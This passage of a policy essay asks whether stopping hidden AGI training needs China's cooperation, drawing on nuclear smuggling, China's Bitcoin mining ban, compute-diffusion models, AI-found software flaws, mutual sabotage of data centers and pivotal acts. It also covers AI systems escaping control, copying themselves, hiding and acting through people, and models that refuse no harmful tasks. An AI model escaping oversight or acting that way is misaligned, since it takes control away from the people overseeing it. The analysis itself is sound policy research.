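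One of them, the Dubai businessman B. S. A. Tahir, arranged for a Malaysian factory to make centrifuge parts for Libya. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described the scheme in a report that relies partly on Tahir's account. The factory had about 30 permanent staff and made precision parts for industries such as cars and oil. Tahir presented the order as oil and gas equipment and sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to advise on production.

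On Tinner's recommendation, the factory bought 300 metric tons of aluminum, in grades that were not controlled, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. Between December 2002 and August 2003, it sent 14 types of parts to Dubai in four shipments. Tinner took back his drawings as soon as each part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He left in October 2003, reportedly taking the hard disk with him.

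That same month, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto seized five containers from the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya. The wooden boxes inside carried the factory's logo. On November 10, CIA and MI6 officers asked Malaysian police for help. Malaysian investigators then went through the factory's records and learned from its staff how Tinner had worked.

This case supports the fourth premise, with a qualification. Foreign intelligence agencies knew more than the Malaysian government, but Italian authorities had to seize the cargo and Malaysian police had to investigate the factory. Before the tip, Malaysia's powers over its own territory had achieved nothing. Even afterward, its nuclear experts couldn't tell from photographs whether the parts were for centrifuges, and no Malaysian law controlled them. A government that wants to stop hidden AI training will also need suitable laws,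 people who know what to look for and, probably, tips from abroad.

About ten weeks after the Malaysian police published their findings, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) required every state to police this kind of activity at home. States must outlaw attempts by private groups to make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and outlaw helping or financing such attempts. They must also account for and guard related materials, control their borders, exports and goods in transit, and punish violations. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding on all members.

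The resolution leaves enforcement to each state's own laws and procedures. It has two gaps that an AI regime would have to avoid. Its definition of "related materials" covers only items in international arrangements or on national control lists, so a state can still miss the next shipment of a grade of aluminum it hasn't listed. It also targets only groups acting without a state's lawful authority, which leaves out government programs. Wood and colleagues add that poor countries struggle to put such controls into practice. China has far more resources, so its government's willingness to enforce the rules matters more than its ability to do so.

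### How AI differs from uranium

Even tiny amounts of enriched uranium can expose a builder. IAEA inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. A trained AI model leaves no such residue. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers run the model on different machines at once and save it repeatedly. Police can still seize the uranium if they raid an enrichment plant late, but if they reach a data center after training ends, they may seize every chip and miss the model. Training methods are even harder to confiscate, since a researcher can remember them.

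In other respects, AI is easier to police. Tinner's colleagues made centrifuge parts from ordinary aluminum on standard machine tools, but only a few large, well-known factories can make advanced AI chips. If the Chinese government wanted to register every new Ascend chip, it could start at SMIC and Huawei, though chips already in circulation would be much harder to find.

AI may leave governments less time to adapt than uranium enrichment did. Enrichment plants took decades to shrink from the size of Oak Ridge to one that fits in a cafeteria. If the training compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need ten in three years.

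### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In June 2021, China banned Bitcoin mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation. Miners use specialized computers to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle and receive new bitcoins when they succeed. To enforce the ban, the government had to find computers whose owners wanted to keep them running. A government enforcing a ban on hidden AI training would face a similar problem.

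The ban seemed to work at once. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's total hashrate fell 38% in June, a drop roughly equal to China's share before the ban. China's reported share was zero in July and August, down from a peak of 75.53% in September 2019, though much of that decline happened before the ban.

But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows China's reported share of mining jumping back to 22.29% in September 2021. It was still 21.11% in January 2022, second only to the United States. Underground miners had spread small operations across many places and used off-grid electricity.

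| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.53% | Locations reported by mining pools |
| Just before the ban | About 38% | Fall in world hashrate in June 2021 |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | Locations reported by mining pools |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | Locations reported by mining pools |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | Locations reported by mining pools |

The zero is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge gets its location data from mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools report where their members appear to connect from, which miners can disguise by routing their connections through another country. This is why Germany and Ireland show implausibly high shares. Cambridge doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites within a month. It thinks many kept operating in July and August behind foreign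 connections, then grew more confident and switched to Chinese ones, which are faster and so cost miners less revenue.

The fall in world hashrate shows that many miners did switch off, since that figure doesn't depend on reported locations. Rauchs interpreted a partial recovery over July and August as a sign that some had moved their machines abroad. The later data suggest that others had turned theirs back on in China.

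By December 2021, world hashrate was almost back to its pre-ban level, so if China's share had fallen from about 38% to 21%, the ban had eliminated a little under half of Chinese mining. The true reduction may have been smaller, since some miners were probably still disguising their location.

Mining also survived in the long run. China was back in third place with 14% of world hashrate at the end of October 2025, according to figures from the tracking service Hashrate Index in a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). Industry sources told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that much of the mining was in Xinjiang, in the far west, but the public data don't show where in China the machines are.

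This is discouraging evidence for AI policing, because China has one of the world's most powerful domestic surveillance systems. If a fifth of the million chips in the earlier example stayed hidden and worked together, they could perform almost 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as Grok 4 took to train. But they would belong to many owners at scattered sites. Unlike miners, who barely need to cooperate, AI builders would have to gather the chips or link them, which would give the police more chances to find them.

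The government also probably didn't try as hard to stop mining as it would to stop something it considered a threat to the state. Mining machines seem to have remained available, since GulfBase reports that the manufacturer Canaan's sales in China were rebounding fast in 2025, whereas a serious ban on AI training would restrict chip sales. Miners also earn money as soon as they start, while a secret training run costs money for months before it produces anything.

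However, a ban on AGI has to meet a much higher standard than a ban on cryptocurrency mining, because it fails if it misses a single group with enough chips. A mining ban that stops half the miners still saves half the electricity.

### China's registration of AI services

China already has stronger controls over AI companies than it had over miners. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have covered services offered to the public, such as chatbots. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this requirement works much like a license. Officials can inspect a provider, ask about its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

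These powers would make it fairly easy for Beijing to stop its leading AI companies from openly training a dangerous system. It knows who they are, and they need its approval to reach Chinese customers. But the measures exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so someone training a model in secret would not have to register anything until the dangerous work was over. The government would have to license training runs or chips to cover hidden training.

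### How much participation would gain

The gain from participation depends on how small a cluster the authorities can find. Suppose foreign intelligence can find single clusters down to 10,000 H100-equivalents, while Chinese police can find anything above 16, the limit in the draft treaty. Chinese policing would then make the largest undetected cluster 625 times smaller. This could keep a dangerous system out of reach of a single hidden cluster for another 5.9 years if the compute needed to build it falls by a factor of three each year, 2.8 years if it falls by a factor of ten, and 1.6 years if it falls by a factor of 60.

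The police would not be that thorough. If they missed Rahman's network of 34 small clusters linked over the internet, the largest undetected run would be only about 39 times smaller than the one foreign intelligence might miss. The time gained would shrink to 3.3 years at threefold annual progress, 1.6 at tenfold and 0.9 at 60-fold. These figures somewhat understate the benefit, because without Chinese help a builder could also link several clusters of just under 10,000 chips each.

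Participation would probably do more to stop established companies than small secret groups. A large developer has offices, customers and well-known staff, so an order to stop would be hard to ignore. Groups with a few hundred chips are more likely to evade a ban, as many Bitcoin miners did, although few of them could train a dangerous system until training costs had fallen much further.

Participation also has to cover Beijing's own laboratories, since China's police won't raid a military data center that the leadership wants to keep running.

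## Whether the leader's continuing advantage makes participation unnecessary

Because falling training costs help American companies too, some critics think the United States can stay ahead and do without China's participation. On this view, export controls only have to keep China far enough behind for the United States to prepare defenses against each new danger before it spreads.

### How falling costs help leaders and followers

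Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, provide the model behind this objection. Spending buys compute, and compute buys performance:

performance = f_a(compute), where compute = f_h(spending)

Here f_h stands for hardware and f_a for algorithms. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

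The model has three developers with constant budgets: a large investor, a smaller company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a system with a dangerous capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to reach X. By the time the smaller company reaches it, the large investor has a more dangerous capability, Y. Eventually even the individual can afford to train a system with X. Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its spread the "critical period". During that time, the leader can warn governments and use its better systems to build defenses.

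However, a large lead in capability may be only a short lead in time. The follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, described earlier, stays tenfold behind no matter how fast shared methods improve, but its delay shrinks from about two years to under seven months as progress speeds up. Faster progress therefore shortens the critical period even if the leader's relative advantage stays the same. People who must replace insecure software or build vaccine factories need time, and an advantage in compute helps them only if it speeds up their work.

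In practice, developers' budgets change and their access to new methods differs. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading companies also keep their best methods secret. Growing budgets and secrecy both widen the lead, but a follower can skip the training by stealing the leader's model or downloading its published weights.

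### Why the leader might stay ahead

A 2025 essay published by Epoch AI argues that companies respond to better algorithms by buying more chips. If they bought fewer, the leader's advantage in compute would shrink. The essay appeared just after DeepSeek had trained its V3 model unusually cheaply, when many commentators expected demand for chips to fall. It points out that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly.

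It gives two reasons. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile because it produces a more capable model. They also make AI cheaper to use, so customers buy more of it in place of other things, such as human labor. The first reason doesn't apply to every improvement. Distillation mostly helps followers, whereas DeepSeek's changes to model design should also help in the largest runs.

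This rebound depends on how easily AI can replace other goods. Some people compare it to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption, but the essay finds the comparison misleading because efficiency usually reduces consumption in modern energy markets. Computer spending's share of GDP rose from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined once most buyers had what they needed. AI spending could level off in the same way if progress stalled near today's chatbots. But the essay estimates that compute spending could rise 100-fold as a share of the American economy if AI could replace most workers.

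Chinese developers have the same incentive to spend more. The rebound therefore widens the American lead only if American companies can buy the extra chips and Chinese companies can't. This part of the objection depends on export controls continuing to work. However, the controls only have to preserve a gap, which is easier than keeping China below a fixed amount of compute.

A leader with more chips can also discover better methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) distinguishes methods that help models of any size from those that help only large ones. Josephson's team combined three methods that work at any size in a small version of GPT-2 and cut the compute needed for a given loss about 3.5-fold, a far smaller gain than that from methods that need scale, such as the transformer. Josephson concludes that export controls slow a rival by making the most valuable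 methods harder to discover and test, but won't stop its progress. The experiments used a model with only 165 million parameters and left out post-training. A rival can also adopt published methods that it could not have discovered itself.

Chips remain valuable after training because companies need them to run the model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run millions of copies of it. Developers increasingly improve performance by letting a model reason for longer. If that makes each copy use 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. A rival with a stolen or downloaded model would still need enough chips to use it widely.

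This helps a leader that needs to check millions of programs for flaws or run many AI researchers at once. It offers less protection against an attacker who needs only one success. Ord notes that someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons needs high performance on just a few tasks. Such a person could get more out of a weaker model by spending heavily on each task.

### Whether small developers catch up

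Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a lead in compute eventually loses most of its value. Their "meek" models are those whose developers have small, fixed budgets. The argument starts from a scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its effective compute, C:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can push the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above that floor can shrink, but each further reduction takes much more compute. In this model, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so a developer with a fixed budget gains almost fourfold in effective compute each year. The leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold.

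The table applies these rates to two developers that both start with $1,000. "Excess loss" is the amount above 1.7.

| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
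| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 19 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", during which governments can concentrate on a few powerful developers. They think later regulation may have to cover data, algorithms and research as well as compute.

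But the ratio in the last column never stops growing, so by that measure the follower falls further behind every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that all three researchers also worked on, shows that whether followers catch up depends on the measure of capability. If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, they eventually do. If it has no limit, they catch up only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. The length of the tasks a model can complete has no obvious limit and has grown much faster than that, so leaders could keep their advantage in it.

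Chess illustrates the difference between absolute and relative capability. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, and the existence of stronger programs on bigger computers does not help him. Those programs can still beat the smartphone, so a lead in compute matters in a contest between machines even after both have far surpassed people.

Fogelson and colleagues apply this to dangerous capabilities. If a model is dangerous once it can reliably guide a novice through key steps toward a weapon, small developers will eventually cross that threshold, and chip controls can only delay them. But a stronger opponent can continue to make a difference when the danger depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, how quickly it acts or how well it adapts to active defenders.

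The evidence so far suggests that followers trail the leader by a short and fairly stable interval. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others work out how to copy it. Gundlach and colleagues found their data inconclusive, since models with similar running costs converged quickly with the best but models of similar size did not. These comparisons cover companies whose budgets are growing, so they don't directly test what happens to a developer with a fixed budget.

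A test with a maximum score can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires models to develop attacks that use real flaws. In May 2026, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivaled the American leaders on key benchmarks. This weakens confidence in a long lead but doesn't disprove Amodei's estimate, since general benchmarks may not measure the most dangerous skills.

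### Adapting before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes the best-known case for using the leader's head start to prepare. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most capable systems of the day from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can track the developers of frontier systems because those systems continue to need large clusters. But a fixed capability soon becomes cheap, and preventing its spread then requires ever more intrusive surveillance that works less and less well.

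Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help power companies and other critical services improve their security, deploy new defensive software widely and plan for recovery after an attack. They could also prepare for biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She also supports delaying the release of open models and improving forecasts of dangerous capabilities, to give people more time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends reducing the harm from a given spread of AI, since limiting its spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

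Toner contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. She imagines a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because the soil contains traces of it. Real bombs still need substantial amounts of enriched uranium, but the spread of centrifuges supports her doubts about denial. It gives less support to replacing participation with adaptation, because states' own restraint did most to prevent new bombs.

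Her argument is also narrower than the objection to rival participation, because it concerns terrorists and other people who would misuse AI, and she explicitly excludes the risk that AI systems take over. She considers export controls more realistic for limiting the number of frontier developers, and sees promise in chip features that could help verify agreements between the United States and China. She doubts that adaptation would be enough if several dangers arrived within a few years.

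### Finding software flaws

The case for relying on a lead is strongest in software security. Attackers and defenders use the same skill, and once defenders fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against updated computers. According to Anthropic, its Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

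After getting access to Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations at first. Attackers who later obtained a similar model would find many of the flaws it could have revealed already fixed. Leicht's *Cut Off* points out that falling costs may soon make Mythos-level ability cheap, but they won't make its successor cheaper than Mythos was. A defender with enough money can therefore move to a better model while attackers catch up with the old one.

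The leader's advantage provides little time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tasks, but on simulated attacks against whole networks it matched one almost seven months older. The simulations had no active defenders, and AISI doesn't claim to know whether open models will match the unusually large advance that Mythos brought.

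After developers find and fix a flaw, users still have to install the fix. A software developer writing as jyn, in *A year to fix security*, calls deployment the hard part that remains. Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw on computers that haven't been updated. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model produced eight working exploits. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

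Follower models can also turn published fixes into working exploits. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A lead of several months in finding flaws doesn't protect users during the days or weeks when a fix is public but not installed.

The Chinese company Z.ai also helped determine how long defenders had to prepare for GLM-5.3, because it delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, American companies have kept tighter control of their strongest hacking models, requiring organizations to register before using them. If Beijing required Chinese developers to wait six months before publishing such models, defenders everywhere would have more time. China's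 participation may be unnecessary for software defense, but it would make that defense considerably easier.

### Engineered pathogens and uncontrolled AI

A lead protects people much less when a better system can't undo the damage a weaker one causes. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Even if the leader's AI designed a treatment quickly, people would have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and an attacker could cause enormous harm before they finished.

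The leader might not have much of an advantage in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Smaller developers could therefore train some dangerous biological models. General models also spread quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the potentially harmful ones.

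The objection could still hold for pathogens if physical defenses were ready in advance. Protective equipment works whether a pathogen was made with help from a strong model or a weak one, and DNA screening can stop some attacks before they start. But these defenses would have to cover the whole world, and a lead of a few months is probably too short to build them from scratch. Toner thought in 2025 that the period for preparing against AI help with known pathogens had already begun.

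Whether people can contain an AI system that escapes human control depends on its absolute ability and the defenses it meets. Which country's company has the best model makes no difference by itself. A more capable American system could help only if its developers controlled it and it could find and stop the escaped one. Such a defense is conceivable, particularly if the leader has far more chips and can run many more copies, but nobody has shown that it would work against a system able to copy itself, hide and act through people.

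In this case, the leader's own progress is also dangerous. To stay ahead, American companies would have to build systems more capable than those they consider dangerous in Chinese hands. If they couldn't control those systems, they couldn't safely use them for defense. If they slowed down to solve the problem, China could catch up, because costs would continue to fall. Pilz and colleagues note that as more developers gained the ability to build dangerous models, a long pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even this might not fully control the models' spread. The objection's main argument comes from their model, but for uncontrollable AI they come close to accepting that rivals must participate.

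### When a lead is enough

The objection succeeds for a given capability if defenders can keep the harm tolerable after it spreads, and if

critical period > time to develop the defense + time to deploy it

The leader will have the capability first, so it must also be able to develop it safely. And it has to repeat the process for each new danger, possibly with less and less time.

Even if the lead is only a few months, a browser that updates itself can probably meet this condition, apart from the brief exposure after each fix becomes public. Old computers in hospitals and power stations are much less likely to. Defenses against engineered pathogens would have to be largely in place before the capability appeared. For AI that could escape control, the leader would need to have already controlled a stronger system and shown that it could contain weaker ones. AGI would combine hacking, biological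 research and the potential to act on its own, so a lead would make China's participation unnecessary only if the United States could defend against the most dangerous of these uses, and protecting software alone would not be enough.

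## Whether a rival's builders can be stopped without its consent

A government that doesn't trust its defenses might try to stop China's builders from outside. The fifth premise is that outsiders can't do this without unacceptable consequences. They could use sabotage, pressure on the Chinese government, or a "pivotal act", in which the first developer to control an AGI uses it to shut down every other project.

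### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that its rivals would be in just as much danger if it lost control of the system. Rivals would therefore attack before a state finished building one, and a state that expected this would not dare to start. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a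 nuclear attack.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on interrupting a project before it succeeds. States would begin with covert sabotage and, if the project continued, move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that one clear reason to attack would be fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation.

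When such a threat succeeds, the threatened government restrains its own developers. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats alone could lead countries to police themselves. That would be participation under pressure, so it wouldn't contradict the fifth premise. An attack would contradict that premise only if it stopped builders whose government wanted them to continue.

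No precedent closely resembles an attack on China. The MIRI paper lists Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear program in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its bombs anyway.

### How much time an attack would gain

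Critics doubt that attacks could do more than slow a large country down. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that after sabotage, developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. It adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games its author has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted AI development.

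Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's leading projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A government that has to protect its data centers has less to spend on research, and one that fortifies them while refusing to negotiate reveals its intentions.

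Falling training costs limit the time such attacks can gain. Suppose a rival has just enough chips for a dangerous training run, and an attack destroys some of them. Even if the rival can't replace them, it can do the run once the compute requirement has fallen to what the remaining chips can supply:

delay = ln(1 / share of chips that survive) / ln *a* years

As before, *a* is the factor by which the requirement falls each year.

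| Chips destroyed | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.3 months | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 12 months | 6.7 months |
| 99% | 50 months | 24 months | 13.5 months |

Replacement chips would shorten the delay caused by destroying a rival's chips, while damage to chip factories or power supplies would lengthen it. Even after destroying nine-tenths of the chips, the attacker would have to strike again within about two years, and perhaps within seven months.

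### Retaliation and warning

Each attack would risk retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They are discussing a Chinese attack on American projects, since the United States leads in AI, but an American attack on China would carry similar risks.

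In a later review of the debate, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates a 25% chance that Chinese threats or attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. He reaches this figure by multiplying three probabilities:

- a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence
- a 60% chance that China then acts to prevent this
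- a 60% chance that the United States backs down.

These are personal judgments, and the odds could be quite different for an American campaign against China. The last step is also a decision by the government under attack, so the estimate is mostly about coercion and much less about whether an attacker could stop a determined government's projects by force.

An attacker also has to know when to act. MIRI expects developers to approach automated research in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments that mainly watch chips and data centers could miss an advance in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less hardware than its American competitors, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. With poor information, a government could overlook a dangerous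 project or attack a harmless one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise limits. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. This is a reasonable answer when the aim is to deter a government, which can take a vague threat seriously, but an attacker who wants to disable a project still has to find it.

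Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

### Smaller and more numerous targets

Sabotage is easiest while dangerous training requires a few huge data centers. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and a dangerous run needs 100,000 of them. To be sure of preventing it, an attacker has to disable more than 90% of the country's chips. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the same run needs only 1,000 chips two years later, and the attacker has to disable more than 99.9%. Foreign intelligence agencies probably could not find clusters that small.

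*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes AI-assisted inspections for a time when AI development needs less compute or fewer large sites. But foreign inspectors could visit small sites across China only with the Chinese government's permission. Replying to Wildeford and Delaney in the comments on their essay, a defender of MAIM accepted that this trend would weaken it. He suggested that states might agree to keep their compute centralized so that each remained vulnerable to the other, and acknowledged that some such measures would need both sides' agreement.

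MAIM would therefore come to depend on the rival's participation as costs fell. Its supporters don't claim it would last without such changes. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to prevent the most destabilizing projects for "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

Governments may also make their projects harder to attack. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for making that infrastructure more resilient. China could do the same. If covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

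MIRI would prefer states to act much earlier, against advanced chip factories or the concentration of compute in large data centers, because these are easier to monitor. Attacks on chip factories could stop a rival's chip supply from growing, but the rival would keep the chips it already had, and freezing the supply gained little time in the earlier example.

### Pressure on the Chinese government

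Sanctions and threats can target the government instead of the builders. If Beijing gave in and closed its laboratories, nonproliferation would still have required its participation, though not its willing consent.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that deterrence could push reluctant states into agreements that benefit both sides. MIRI adds that deterrence succeeds only if the threatened harm outweighs what the other state expects to gain by continuing. If Chinese leaders believed that AGI would determine whether their country remained a great power, sanctions would seem minor by comparison. Leaders who already feared losing control of AGI would be easier to persuade.

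China would probably be more willing to stop its developers under American pressure if the United States offered to stop its own. Delaney similarly argues that Washington would be more willing to slow down under Chinese pressure if China also limited its own AI.

Pressure is less useful against hidden builders. A government that gave in reluctantly could close the laboratories foreigners knew about, make little effort to find others, and hide its own program. MIRI warns that other states would have to examine very closely any inspections they obtained by coercion. They would also have to maintain the pressure for as long as the ban lasted, while China adapted to it, as it has begun to adapt to chip controls.

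### The pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was building a system that destroys every GPU in the world. He offered it to illustrate how powerful the system would have to be, and said it wasn't what he would actually do.

Inside China, the AI would have to find every group that could train AGI, including groups that the Chinese police couldn't find. It would have to stop them even if the government resisted, and then keep them from starting again. As training costs fell, it would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. The AI, or whoever controlled it, would in effect take over part of the Chinese state's authority over its territory.

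Yudkowsky thought consent would come too late because every group able to build AGI would have to agree to a voluntary halt. He expected several more groups to gain that ability within about two years of the first. The leader might have less time than he supposed, since Chinese developers are only months behind.

According to MIRI, Yudkowsky later used a 2023 *TIME* magazine article to call for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. Governments that joined would have to be willing to bomb a data center that violated the moratorium in a country that had not joined.

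Developers attempting a pivotal act must first solve alignment, meaning they can make a very powerful AI reliably do what they intend. If they wrongly think they have, they will give an uncontrolled system the task of overpowering every other country's AI projects. A weaker system would be safer, but Yudkowsky himself argued that any AI weak enough to be safe without alignment would be too weak to carry out a pivotal act.

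The act would also look like an attack, and China could respond with nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that a state could gain lasting dominance only if it reduced the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads usable.

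Experts disagree about how secure nuclear forces would be against advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that such AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defense almost perfect. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. The paper adds that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

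Even if a pivotal act targeted only AI projects and left China's nuclear weapons alone, Chinese leaders would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether a system that had just disabled their data centers was about to disable their missiles. The United States could promise in advance to respect China's sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers writing that promise into the rules that govern a model's behavior. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once no other country could pressure it.

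Planning for a pivotal act could also cause harm long before anyone attempted it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that aiming for one makes the race to AGI worse. Developers who expect a competitor to shut them down by force have reason to hurry and hide their work, and little reason to share what they learn about safety. Governments would have similar incentives. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, so an American plan to shut down its projects might prompt it to start racing.

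Such a plan would also be the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how states behave, China would try to sabotage the American project before it could produce an AI capable of a pivotal act.

### A weaker form of the claim

The table compares how well these approaches could stop builders in China.

| Approach | Against a nuclear-armed state | Against hidden builders | Over decades |
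|---|---|---|---|
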